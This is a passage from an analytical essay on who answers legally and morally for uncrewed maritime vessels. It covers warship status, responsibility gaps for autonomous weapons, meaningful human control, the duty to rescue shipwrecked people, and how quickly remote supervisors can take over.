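The UK Ministry of Defence favours interpreting Article 29 by its purpose. In a November 2021 submission to the House of Lords, quoted in The Conversation, it argued that the article confirms a state's responsibility for its warships and requires "an accountable system of discipline" for the people who operate them. It concluded that the article should apply to uncrewed military vessels. The Lords' report left the question open, but noted the lack of international regulation and called for work with like-minded partners.

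The argument about discipline is stronger than the one about state responsibility. A state is already responsible for what its armed forces do, whether they use a frigate or a torpedo. Article 31 of UNCLOS also makes it responsible when one of its non-commercial government ships breaks a coastal state's rules and causes damage, even if the ship is not a warship. But applying Article 29 adds a commissioned officer named on an official list and operators whom a military court can try. This would make it harder for a navy to hand an armed USV to a contractor. The Ministry also has an interest in this reading, because it would allow Britain's uncrewed vessels to attack and to enforce blockades.

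State responsibility is mainly a matter between governments. Suppose the uncrewed cargo ship that killed a fisherman had instead been a foreign navy's USV. His family could not ask a local court to seize the vessel as security for their claim, because it is immune. They would have to persuade their own government to take up the case, or sue in the foreign state's courts if its law allows this. That state might pay compensation without naming the officer who sent the USV.

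### A civilian aboard with a stop button

Some "uncrewed" naval vessels have people on them. In late 2023, four US Navy prototypes operated in the western Pacific. Cheema and Sarandinaki report that two of them, Ranger and Mariner, had civilian crews ordered to observe and "not interfere unless absolutely necessary". Press reports described a large red button that would stop the ship and return it to manual control within seconds.

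If the civilian mariner is the captain, the ship looks like a naval auxiliary, a support vessel that civilians often command and that may not carry out attacks. Cheema and Sarandinaki conclude that the Navy would have to commission it as a warship and replace the civilian with a naval officer before using it in combat. If an officer ashore is the captain, the ship might still count as a warship, but the button makes it harder to claim that the officer is in full control.

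They are more definite about individual responsibility. People decided to build the vessel, set its limits and launch it, and the remote commander is responsible for any violation of the law, no matter how weak her control is. In their view, the main question in international law is whether someone can be held responsible.

That fairly describes a duty of office but, as with the master of a merchant ship, it does not show that the commander is to blame. Suppose the USV is turning away from a ferry when the civilian misreads the situation and presses the button. The ship stops in the ferry's path, and the officer ashore learns of it after the collision. She has to account for the arrangements on board, but the civilian made the decision, under an order that left him to judge what was "absolutely necessary". The Navy could reduce this problem by stating in writing who is in command, when a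 person aboard may press the button and who has control afterwards.

### Answering for an attack that comes weeks later

Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, ask whether an armed robot is better understood as a vessel or as a weapon. It is a war crime for a warship to fire on an enemy that has clearly surrendered, but if a submarine's torpedo is already on its way when the enemy ship surrenders, the sinking is a tragedy but not a crime. An officer who launches a robot as a weapon is therefore judged by what she knew at launch, whereas a robot that counts as a vessel would have to recognise the surrender itself.

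The weapon view becomes less plausible as the delay between launch and attack grows. At 40 knots a torpedo covers 10 nautical miles in 15 minutes, and little about the target is likely to change in that time. A ship making 12 knots can travel about 5,500 nautical miles in 19 days. An officer who launches an armed UUV for a three-week mission cannot know which ships will be near it at the end. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that a delay of days rather than hours might undermine confidence that the weapon discriminates well enough to be ethical.

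Sparrow and Lucas see two difficulties with having the vehicle contact a human supervisor whenever the risk of hitting the wrong target passes a threshold. The vehicle would have to estimate its own risk of error, which may be no easier than identifying the target, and it would have to break communications silence to contact the supervisor.

The law requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions, and a vehicle with no crew can take risks that would be unreasonable for a crewed submarine, such as surfacing for a better look, using active sonar or waiting for permission to attack. On the strictest version of this argument, fully autonomous attacks would be unethical. Sparrow and Lucas note the reply that losing the vehicle may endanger friendly forces who rely on it. This is a good reason for silence on some missions, but the commander should have to show that it applies to the particular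 mission, because silence also removes a safeguard for other people.

US policy leaves this choice to commanders, within limits. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and judgment is a looser requirement than control. A commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the type of target, the area and the period in which the weapon may attack. If the weapon cannot complete its attacks within those limits, it must stop or request further input from an operator.

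Senior officials also have to approve most weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The 2023 version of the directive exempts some weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against objects rather than people, but only where an operator is supervising, so the exemption would not cover a UUV out of contact. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it within 30 days of any change to the directive and to report annually, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These approvals give investigators more people to question, but the directive does not specify how to divide blame between an official who approved a weapon and an officer who used it.

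In 2019, states participating in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons agreed on guiding principles, one of which is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The principles are not binding and do not specify which person is responsible. The expert group is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single state can block stronger wording.

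In *Military autonomous underwater vehicles*, Tärnholm and Liwång (2022) examined what a three-week mission without human contact would demand of a navy. In their two fictional missions, a small AUV leaves Southland for a harbour in Northland, with which Southland is in conflict. It has to avoid neutral Eastland, a demilitarised zone, fishing areas and many civilian ships. In one mission it is unarmed and records the ships that enter and leave the harbour, and in the other it can attack designated ships. Tärnholm and Liwång analysed each mission in three layers: the technology, how people and organisations use it, and the laws and ethical principles that govern its use.

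For the unarmed AUV, they found that control mattered mainly for completing the mission, since a small vehicle can do limited harm. For the armed one, they saw a particular problem in the long interval between launch and attack, partly because it could affect the navy's ability to abort. They concluded that control depends on the organisation as well as the vehicle. Commanders must understand what the AUV can and cannot do, and investigators must be able to trace every decision to a person's technical understanding and moral judgment.

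Tärnholm and Liwång also argue that legal and ethical debate focuses on unlikely worst cases while engineers consider expected benefits, and that this imbalance makes navies reluctant to adopt AUVs. They recommend using unarmed vehicles first to learn how reliable they are and build trust.

Their study usefully shows where questions of accountability arise, but both missions are hypothetical. They did not test a vehicle, interview commanders or study an accident, so they argue that the imbalance they describe exists but have not measured it. They also do not say who should be held accountable if the armed AUV sinks the wrong ship. Starting with unarmed vehicles is sensible, but a good record of counting ships would be little evidence that an AUV can decide which ones to attack.

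### Shipwrecked enemies

The duty to rescue people at sea continues in wartime. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention requires the parties to a conflict, after each engagement, to take "all possible measures" without delay to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick, including enemies. The equivalent duty on land applies "at all times". *The Sea Is Still Cruel* (Opinio Juris, 2017) points out that only the naval rule requires a commander to identify when the engagement has ended. That could be difficult if an armed UUV remains in the area for weeks.

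Uncrewed vessels create a further problem. If the only vessel near the survivors has no means of helping them, "all possible measures" may amount to nothing. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017), in *Naval robots and rescue*, warn that navies could in this way design the duty out of existence. They note that the engineers who make these choices have little reason to fear ending up in the water themselves. They argue that designers should give larger vessels, and those that operate alone for long periods, at least some capacity to help. They describe three kinds:

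- detecting likely survivors and reporting their position to any ship that could reach them, including an enemy ship;
- releasing life rafts or flotation devices, which a UUV might do while submerged;
- taking survivors on board, which only very large vessels could attempt and which the researchers considered beyond the technology of the time.

The objection is that the law requires only what is possible with the equipment a navy has. Torpedoes, mines and cruise missiles have never carried life rafts, and few people think this makes them unlawful. On this view, robots are also tools, so the duty to rescue belongs to the people who use them. Rescue equipment would make a vessel larger and more expensive, and sending a report or releasing a raft could reveal a UUV's position.

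Sparrow and colleagues reply that a torpedo destroys itself, whereas an armed USV remains after the attack and probably has sensors that could detect a life raft. If the duty to help survivors belongs to people, they need equipment that lets them fulfil it. The usual excuse for leaving survivors, that a rescue would endanger the crew, does not apply to an uncrewed vessel. The researchers accept exceptions where losing the vessel would put other lives at risk.

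The objection seems stronger as an interpretation of Article 18, which covers what parties must do after an engagement, not what they must buy. The reply is persuasive as an argument about what navies ought to do, at least for reporting survivors, which would usually be cheap. The duty also falls on each party as a whole, so a navy whose USV cannot help still has to consider sending a ship or an aircraft. PHAP's *Updating the ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention* notes that satellites and uncrewed aircraft can help locate people in the water. All of these measures depend on someone learning that there are survivors.

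If an uncrewed vessel carries no life raft, its commander cannot release one to survivors. The people who approved the design, perhaps ten years earlier, should answer for the missing raft. The commander would still have to explain why she sent that vessel to attack a crewed ship where nobody else could reach the survivors.

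## Can a person fairly be blamed for what an unsupervised robot did?

The master of a merchant ship and the commander of a naval vessel must answer for their vessels because of their office, but whether they deserve blame is a separate question. Most people think it unfair to blame someone for harm she could neither prevent nor foresee, and the operator of an AUV is often in that position by the time something goes wrong. Since 2004, philosophers have argued about whether this leaves a responsibility gap. For most maritime robots, the gap seems narrower than its proponents claim because people can foresee and control much before launch, but some gap remains.

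### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves praise or blame only if she could control what she did and was aware of what she was bringing about. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* traces these two conditions back to Aristotle. It makes sense to extend the awareness condition to what she could reasonably have foreseen, because otherwise careless people could escape blame by not thinking.

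Suppose a survey company sends an AUV on a 12-hour mission to map the route of a seabed cable. The pilot launches it at 06:00, and it loses contact when it dives. At 14:00, while surfacing to correct its position by satellite, it hits a dinghy from below and throws a fisherman into the water, breaking his arm. The impact also breaks the AUV's antenna, so the pilot first hears of the accident from the coastguard.

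Without supervision, the pilot has only the control and knowledge she had at launch. At 14:00 she could not control the AUV and did not know the dinghy was there. With a live picture and a working command link, she might have seen the dinghy and stopped the ascent. But at 06:00 she could have chosen another route, programmed the AUV not to surface in the fishing ground, or kept it ashore. She also had a chart, a forecast and perhaps some idea of how many boats fish there.

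People blame a drunk driver even if he could not steer by the time he hit someone, because he knew the danger when he decided to drive. Similarly, the pilot is to blame if launching the AUV with those settings was unreasonably risky. If the risk was reasonable, she helped to cause the accident but is not to blame for it.

Whether she is to blame depends largely on how precisely she had to foresee the harm. A sensible standard is that she should have been able to foresee the kind of accident, here an AUV surfacing under a small boat, and roughly how likely it was. If she had to foresee the particular boat and time, this dinghy at 14:00, hardly anyone would ever be to blame for an accident on an unsupervised mission. But she would be to blame for all of them if it were enough to know that accidents happen at sea.

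### Machines that learn during a mission

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines nobody has enough control or knowledge to be responsible. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. This requires her to know the relevant facts and to be able to choose between alternatives.
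2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control because the manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead.
3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
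5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. Society will therefore face harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

Matthias illustrates the argument with a Mars rover. In one version, a technician on Earth drives it through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes. If it falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society shares the cost. In another version, the rover steers itself, using stored images of the terrain it has crossed and estimates of how difficult each stretch was. If it falls into a hole because of what it learned on Mars, the technician can say he gave no command, and the programmer can say the algorithm was suitable and worked correctly.

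The signal delay and the learning are separate problems, and an AUV may have only one of them. An AUV that follows fixed rules may be impossible to contact, but its pilot can work out before launch when it will surface. Suppose instead that its software learns, in a strong current, to surface every 20 minutes rather than every four hours. The pilot could not have predicted this from the AUV's settings at launch.

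She could still have limited what it learned to do. For example, she could have set a minimum interval between ascents that the software could not change. If designers stop the learning before launch, they can also test the finished version. But Matthias points out that nobody can inspect the knowledge in a neural network as they could a list of rules.

People often take responsibility for risks without a guarantee of the outcome. A surgeon who knows that an operation fails in 3% of cases can still answer for the decision to operate. Matthias dismisses statistical evidence because knowing that 97% of lifts perform well does not guarantee that a particular lift will. Yet he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. His argument is therefore more convincing about a single unexpected action than about the decision to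 put the machine into use.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a related argument about war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. The argument is:

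1. To fight a war justly, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, particularly those of civilians.
2. The more autonomous a weapon is, the more its choices depend on its own reasons and experience instead of its design or orders.
3. At some point the designers are no longer responsible, because they could neither control nor predict its choices. They may also have warned the buyer of this.
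4. At some point the commander is no longer responsible either, because orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them.
5. The weapon itself cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. With a sufficiently autonomous weapon, therefore, nobody is justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
7. It is therefore unethical to use such a weapon.

Sparrow argues that respect requires someone to be responsible for deaths in war. He thinks an army owes its enemies at least the recognition that their deaths matter enough for someone to answer for them, and that relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why. He accepts that accidents for which no one is responsible happen in every war, but he objects to a weapon that typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

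He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to be responsible for what they do. In his view, the autonomous weapons of 2007 did not yet raise this problem, because they resembled other long-range weapons that may go astray. But he expected weapons to become more independent, and mentioned MANTA, a UUV the US Navy was researching to find and destroy enemy submarines by itself.

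The answer depends on what "autonomous" means. If it means only that a UUV is hard to predict, its commander seems responsible much as for an inaccurate shell. If it means something closer to human choice, it is doubtful that any maritime robot is autonomous. Sparrow insists that he means more than unpredictability, but admits that the sense in which the machine could have chosen otherwise must remain "somewhat mysterious". Until someone explains that sense, the claim that a commander loses responsibility is hard to apply to an actual vehicle.

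### The person who launches it accepts the risk

A common reply is that whoever sends an unpredictable machine on a mission accepts the risk that it will cause harm. Sparrow attributes this view to the armed forces that want to use autonomous weapons. He accepts it for artillery, since a commander who orders long-range fire remains responsible for shells that miss. But he finds it an odd way to treat weapons that their supporters call "smart", and he thinks holding the commander responsible becomes unfair when the machine really chooses its targets.

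Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use his comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is responsible for killings by the children he abducted and armed. It is at least negligent to give someone a weapon they are not competent to use, and the same applies to a commander who deploys a robot that is not quite competent to choose its targets. They accept that a responsibility gap can exist when young children kill and their parents could not have foreseen it, but they deny that this excuses people who arm a robot and send it to fight.

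In the survey case, the pilot is to blame if she knew that the AUV might surface unexpectedly and sent it into a fishing ground anyway. The reply is weaker if a convincing but mistaken test report had led her to believe that the AUV would surface only every four hours. She would then have accepted only the risk described in the report, which was much smaller than the real one.

### Several people can share the responsibility

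Simpson and Müller also divide responsibility among the people who set standards for a machine, build it and use it. In their example, if a bridge with a five-ton weight limit collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the responsibility lies with the engineer and probably the inspector too. For military robots, public authorities would have a duty to regulate, engineers to build to the required standard, and commanders to stay within the specified limits.

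*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises a different model, from the philosopher Sven Nyholm. Nyholm thinks people can answer for machines they supervise and direct, just as they can for other people, even when they don't control the immediate cause of the harm. Nobody supervises an AUV while it is out of contact, so the argument has to rest on the directions people gave beforehand.

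Several people might have contributed to the fisherman's injury. The manufacturer might have known that the AUV surfaced more often in strong currents and failed to say so. The company might have cancelled a trial in such currents to save two days, and the pilot might have crossed the fishing ground to shorten the route. Each would then be partly to blame, and looking only at the pilot would miss most of the explanation.

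But dividing responsibility does not help if nobody is at fault, as when the manufacturer tested the AUV properly, the company trained the pilot and the pilot followed a sound plan. It is also hard to do in practice. *Find the Gap* describes how modern organisations spread decisions among so many people that hardly anyone is in the right position to answer to the people the system harms. The pilot might then take the blame simply because she was closest to the accident.

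### A person can take on responsibility with the job

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggest that a person could agree in advance to take responsibility for what a machine does, even if nothing but this agreement links her to its actions. In return, she would receive the prestige of a high office. A naval captain's duty of office is similar.

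The AUV's pilot could sign a statement before launch that she will answer for the vehicle until it is recovered. It would then be fair to demand an explanation from her, and perhaps to remove her from her post after a serious failure. But the statement would not show that she did anything wrong. Similarly, someone who hires a hall and promises to pay for any damage owes money when a guest breaks a window, even though he did not break it.

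The agreement must also be fair. A senior officer with prestige, good information and the power to cancel a mission is well placed to accept it, but a pilot on a short contract who would lose her job by refusing to launch is not. The company should not be able to pass its responsibility to her by having her sign a form.

Whether a person can take on responsibility by agreement may depend on the kind of responsibility. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* distinguishes writers who are mainly concerned with who deserves punishment from those, such as Kiener, who are concerned with the obligation to explain and justify conduct. An agreement can create that obligation, but it is much harder to see how a promise could make an innocent person deserve punishment.

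### Some gaps may be tolerable

Engineers cannot make any system perfectly safe, and Simpson and Müller use this to argue that some failures may be nobody's fault. They use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system must be. Setting this level involves weighing the cost of building the system, its value, the likely harm and who bears the risk. A bridge that meets the standard might still collapse and kill people in the kind of rainstorm that comes once in 300 years. If making the bridge stronger would have wasted resources needed elsewhere, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

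Simpson and Müller think the same could be true of an armed robot if it poses less risk to non-combatants than human forces would, and if that risk is as low as is technologically feasible. They imagine a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. The non-combatant's death would be a tragedy, but using the robot might be permissible, and if so, nobody would be to blame. The robot's owner or user could still owe compensation. They make the same distinction between blame and compensation for a drug company whose malaria medicine has rare but serious side effects.

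This reply is strong, but it depends heavily on what the AUVs are compared with. Suppose crewed survey boats injure four people in every 100,000 days of surveying and AUVs injure one. Local fishermen are then safer with AUVs and have little reason to object. But if no crewed boat would have surveyed the fishing ground, the fishermen would have faced no risk from surveying without the AUV. The survey company would then need another justification, such as a benefit to the fishermen or their consent.

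Danaher goes further and argues that society should sometimes welcome a gap when people face tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something morally important. Doctors face such a choice when they do not have enough ventilators for their patients. Delegating the choice to a machine could relieve people of part of the burden, but only if society accepts that nobody is fully responsible for the result. This argument might apply to a USV that finds two groups of survivors and has one life raft, but it does not apply to the dinghy, because no one had to choose between two victims.

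Danaher reports that another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, denies there is a gap. Tigard thinks that if neither the machine nor any person is a fitting target for blame, it is a mistake to demand that someone be blamed. That seems right about some accidents, but the fisherman may want more than someone to blame. Danaher cites a European Commission report that distinguishes having no one to blame from having no one to explain what happened or pay for it. The fisherman can reasonably be expected to accept that nobody was to blame, but not to go without an explanation and pay his own medical bills.

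Human organisations also leave victims with nobody to blame, so rejecting robots for this reason alone would be inconsistent. But the failings of human organisations are a poor reason to accept a gap in blame that better testing, clearer orders or a different route would have prevented.

### Does a more reliable machine settle the question?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin reaches the opposite conclusion to Sparrow's. He argues that if a machine can make lethal decisions more reliably than a person, it is unethical not to use it. Simpson and Müller call this argument consequentialist, meaning that it judges the use of robots by the number of lives lost. They note that Arkin expects robots to put civilians at less risk than human soldiers do, while the robotics researcher Noel Sharkey expects the reverse.

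Suppose Arkin is right, and that in similar operations human forces would wrongly kill ten civilians and robots would wrongly kill two. That is a strong reason to use the robots. Forbidding them because nobody would be to blame for the two deaths would mean eight more civilians wrongly killed, and it is hard to believe that respect for civilians requires this.

But even with the lower total, the families of the two still need to know what happened and who will answer for it. Better reliability can also make it harder to find someone to blame. A commander who sends a UUV to attack is plainly reckless if it misidentifies one ship in five. If it misidentifies only one in 100,000, she may have had good reason to trust it, and nobody may be at fault when it sinks the wrong ship. Reliability is a reason to use the machine, but the navy still has to decide who will explain its failures and pay for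 them.

Sparrow later took a more moderate view of some uses. In *Robots and respect*, he provisionally concluded that the criticisms he had reviewed did not rule out autonomous weapons in certain constrained roles, although using them against infantry in cities was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. Hunting submarines in deep water seems a plausible example of such a role, but the question of who answers for a mistake would still have to be settled.

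### Liable "even if unforeseen"

Brutzman and colleagues, the Naval Postgraduate School researchers who attach constraints to mission orders, agree with Sparrow that a robot cannot bear moral responsibility. They consider it an inanimate object, however intelligent it appears. But they conclude that a specific person must bear responsibility, and that a commander can do so without watching the robot throughout its mission.

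The researchers reason from how navies already work. A commander can take responsibility for a distant unit if it is qualified for the task, understands its orders and can recognise whether it is succeeding and staying within its constraints. The researchers would trust a robot on similar terms. They also assume that robots do what people have programmed them to do, even when this is not what people meant. This assumption is reasonable for a vehicle that follows fixed rules, but Matthias denies that it holds for a machine that learns during its mission.

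A 2017 draft by the same group bases liability, whether legal or moral, on the assumption that the people involved could reasonably foresee the outcomes. But a few lines later it makes anyone who deploys a system capable of lethal action liable for what the system does, "even if unforeseen".

The two statements can be reconciled if "unforeseen" outcomes include those that someone could have foreseen but didn't. A commander who never thought about fishing boats did not foresee hitting one, but she could have. The draft supports this reading elsewhere by limiting operators' responsibility to outcomes they are in a position to foresee and prevent. But then nobody is liable for a death that no one could have foreseen, although the researchers wanted a specific person to be responsible for what a robot does.

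A better solution is to separate moral blame from strict liability. The commander would deserve blame only for what she could have foreseen and prevented, but the navy or company would have to pay for the harm whether or not she was to blame. Simpson and Müller point out that legal liability does not imply moral blame. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

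The drawback is that this leaves part of the gap open. After an unforeseeable death, the family would receive money and an explanation but have nobody to blame. Sparrow could fairly object that they are owed more. Brutzman and colleagues would have to give up the claim that the deployer is morally liable for everything the robot does. Commanders might also take less care if the navy pays, and a rich company might treat injuries as a cost of doing business.

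Even so, this is better than blaming a commander for something she could not have known. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible when they lacked the necessary control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. But somebody independent should decide whether an outcome was unforeseeable, since everyone involved has a reason to claim it was.

### Tracking and tracing

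The idea of meaningful human control is to make sure, before anything goes wrong, that people have enough control to be responsible. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that its legal meaning is still vague and contested. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give it a more exact meaning through two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
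- Tracing: it is always possible to trace what the system did to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must properly understand the system and its moral significance.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who developed these conditions from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, argue that a person "in the loop" may still lack meaningful control. She might press a button automatically whenever a light comes on, have too little information or too few options, or misunderstand what the system can do.

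In the survey case, the pilot wants the AUV to stay submerged in the fishing ground because surfacing there might hurt someone. Suppose the AUV obeys the charted boundary but surfaces under a dinghy ten metres outside it. It has followed the instruction without tracking the pilot's reason for it. It would track that reason better if it also listened for engines, used sonar to look for hulls above it, and delayed its ascent when it detected a boat.

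Tracing requires that someone understand how the AUV works in practice. Perhaps an engineer at the supplier knows that the sonar misses small wooden hulls but doesn't know that the AUV will be working among dinghies. The pilot knows about the dinghies but not that the sonar can miss them. Together they have all the relevant facts, but neither understands the danger. The company could fix this by having them talk before launch.

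### Is such control possible at sea?

Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, argue that meaningful human control is unworkable in some maritime uses. They require a human operator to be involved in every ethically important decision and to have the expertise to assess it. On this view, a person who only decides when and how to use a system does not have meaningful control over what it does afterwards. They identify several barriers:

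- Rubber stamping: an operator approves the system's decisions without being able to assess them, because she lacks expertise or time.
- Automation bias: even experts give too much weight to what an automated system tells them, sometimes against their own better judgment.
- Poor communications: an operator cannot supervise every decision over the weak links available at sea, especially underwater.
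- Missing sensations: a person ashore cannot feel a ship's unusual vibrations or how it responds to the waves, and current sensors do not fully capture them. Albrecht and colleagues accept that she may still be able to intervene meaningfully, though perhaps less safely.
- Conflict with autonomy: if a person properly checks every decision, the system loses much of its speed and independence. If she keeps up with the system, her checks may become meaningless.

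Albrecht and colleagues conclude that highly autonomous systems are unjustifiable where avoiding a responsibility gap is essential, as they think it may be for weapons. In such cases, AI should support human decisions or take over only the parts of a task that are not ethically critical. Where the risk is demonstrably low and there are no special ethical concerns, they think thorough testing and strict governance can replace meaningful human control. An AUV measuring salinity in an empty part of the ocean would presumably qualify.

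Albrecht and colleagues' claim that meaningful human control is the only answer to responsibility gaps so far is too strong. Champagne and Tonkens offer another answer, and so do Simpson and Müller, even if neither is complete. Albrecht and colleagues rely on a conceptual argument and earlier research on automation bias in general. They did not measure how often maritime operators approve decisions without assessing them.

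The best reply is that a person can control a robot without approving each of its decisions. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends mainly on how well a system's behaviour matches people's reasons and changes with them, and less on a direct causal connection. An AUV can track people's reasons without a communications link if its designers and pilot have given it suitable limits and it can detect the relevant facts. A pilot with three days to examine a mission plan also has more opportunity to understand what she is approving than one with ten seconds to approve a change of course, although she could still sign the plan without reading it.

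The reply is weakest when the AUV meets a situation that nobody prepared it for. If a fishing boat sank nearby and left its crew in the water, the pilot would want the AUV to stop its survey, surface and send the crew's position. But the AUV would have no instruction to do so and she could not contact it, so it would continue to map the seabed. It would not be tracking her reasons, and Albrecht and colleagues are right that she would have no meaningful control over its response.

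For a survey AUV, the company can reduce this problem by keeping missions short and choosing quiet waters. That is much harder for an armed UUV that spends three weeks alone among ships its commander cannot identify beforehand. Unless the navy can limit the mission enough to foresee which ships the UUV will meet, Albrecht and colleagues have the better argument, and a person should decide whether to attack.

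## Can a remote supervisor take over in time?

A remote supervisor can often take over in time if she is already watching the vessel and its alert reaches her several minutes before she must act. If she is busy with another ship, or the sensors detect a small boat late, she may have no realistic chance, even with a live picture and a working command link.

### Why people monitor reliable automation poorly

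In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed submarines, published an experiment in which volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours. The hand moved in regular steps, and they had to respond whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. The jumps were easy to see, but people missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Someone supervising an autonomous ship has a similar job, watching hours of normal readings for a rare event that she must not miss.

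Making the automation more reliable makes it harder for a remote operator to take over. Suppose a navigation system needs help once in every 1,000 hours. An operator who watches one ship for 1,700 hours a year will take over fewer than twice a year on average, so she has little reason to expect trouble on any given shift and hardly any practice at dealing with it. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects one operator to oversee several ships on long ocean crossings and to lose skills and "ship sense" because she seldom needs to intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the difficult ones to operators, who then rarely practise them.

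An operator whose attention has drifted also has to rebuild her picture of the situation. IMO defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. An officer who has been steering for an hour already has this picture, but an operator responding to an alarm has to find out which contact caused it, whether the ship is already turning, and whether a turn to starboard would put it in front of a third vessel. She can take the controls in a second, but finding this out takes longer.

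### How long do people need?

Captains are used to taking over a ship they were not watching, because junior officers call them to the bridge when something goes wrong. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), asked 47 master mariners about these calls. The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and the longest estimate was 10 minutes. Years of experience made almost no difference to the estimates. In the most stressful calls they remembered, the captains had about 8 minutes before it was too late to act.

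These figures come from memory, and they include the walk to the bridge, which a console operator does not have to make. But the captains also had a colleague on the bridge to explain what was happening, whereas the operator of an uncrewed ship may have only alarms. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains found the colleague's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective.

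The best available estimate of takeover time is much lower for someone already in the control room. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites first experiments by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeover takes more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. It would presumably take longer in a busy strait at night.

The most informative controlled experiment on what makes a takeover go badly is *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024). It put 32 people, some navigators and some video gamers, in a simulator. Each participant supervised either one vessel or three and watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes. The automation then detected a critical event and handed over control. In a second intervention, the participant had to notice the event and take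 over without being asked. Participants had either 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

Participants did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, had less time, or lacked decision-support software. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but made only a minor difference to performance. This is mildly encouraging, but half an hour of monitoring is a small part of an eight-hour watch, and participants in an experiment know that something is likely to happen.

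Two Japanese studies from June 2026 are more recent but provide less evidence about how quickly supervisors can take over. Both are part of MEGURI 2040, an autonomous shipping project that the Nippon Foundation supports. In Kato (2026), *Monitoring of One Vessel*, 16 deck officers worked in pairs to supervise one ship from a simulated remote centre. One officer monitored the ship and the other decided when to take evasive action. The navigation system alerted them if another vessel was due to pass too close within 12 minutes. In a second experiment they handled the ship with a 30-second communication delay.

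Kato measured officers' opinions about the skills needed, but did not report takeover times or errors. The officers rated every proposed skill as necessary and stressed experience on board. Kato suggests from their answers that the person who decides on evasive action may need more than five years at sea. But nine of the 16 officers were captains, and people with long careers at sea might be expected to value that experience. The study also assumed daylight, good visibility, light wind and a qualified person on board with final responsibility, none of which an uncrewed ship at night can rely on.

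In *Multi-vessel Monitoring* (Murai, 2026), a captain monitored four vessels from replayed navigation data while an eye tracker and a heart monitor recorded his responses. Where he looked depended on how congested the water was, and his mental workload stayed stable. This shows that an experienced captain can follow four ships without obvious strain. But he never had to take over a vessel, and one would also expect a stable workload in someone who had missed a problem. Murai does not state how many captains took part, and attributes the result partly to knowledge of the ship and the sea area.

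### When the takeover causes the accident

Handing control to a person can also make things worse. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, by Lynch, Banks and colleagues, examines the June 2018 crash of a Watchkeeper, an uncrewed British military aircraft, at West Wales Airport. The study came from the University of Southampton and the defence company Thales UK.

The aircraft was landing itself in a gusty crosswind. Its landing system failed to detect contact with the ground, so it abandoned the landing and began to climb for another attempt. By then the aircraft had drifted off the runway, and the pilots in the ground station saw grass on the video feed and believed it had landed there. They missed an alert on another display that showed the system had aborted the landing, because the alert was not prominent. Two to four seconds after the automatic abort (the study gives both figures), the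 first pilot ordered a manual abort, which had no effect. He cut the engine about two seconds later. The aircraft fell from 40 feet and glided across a road into a tree.

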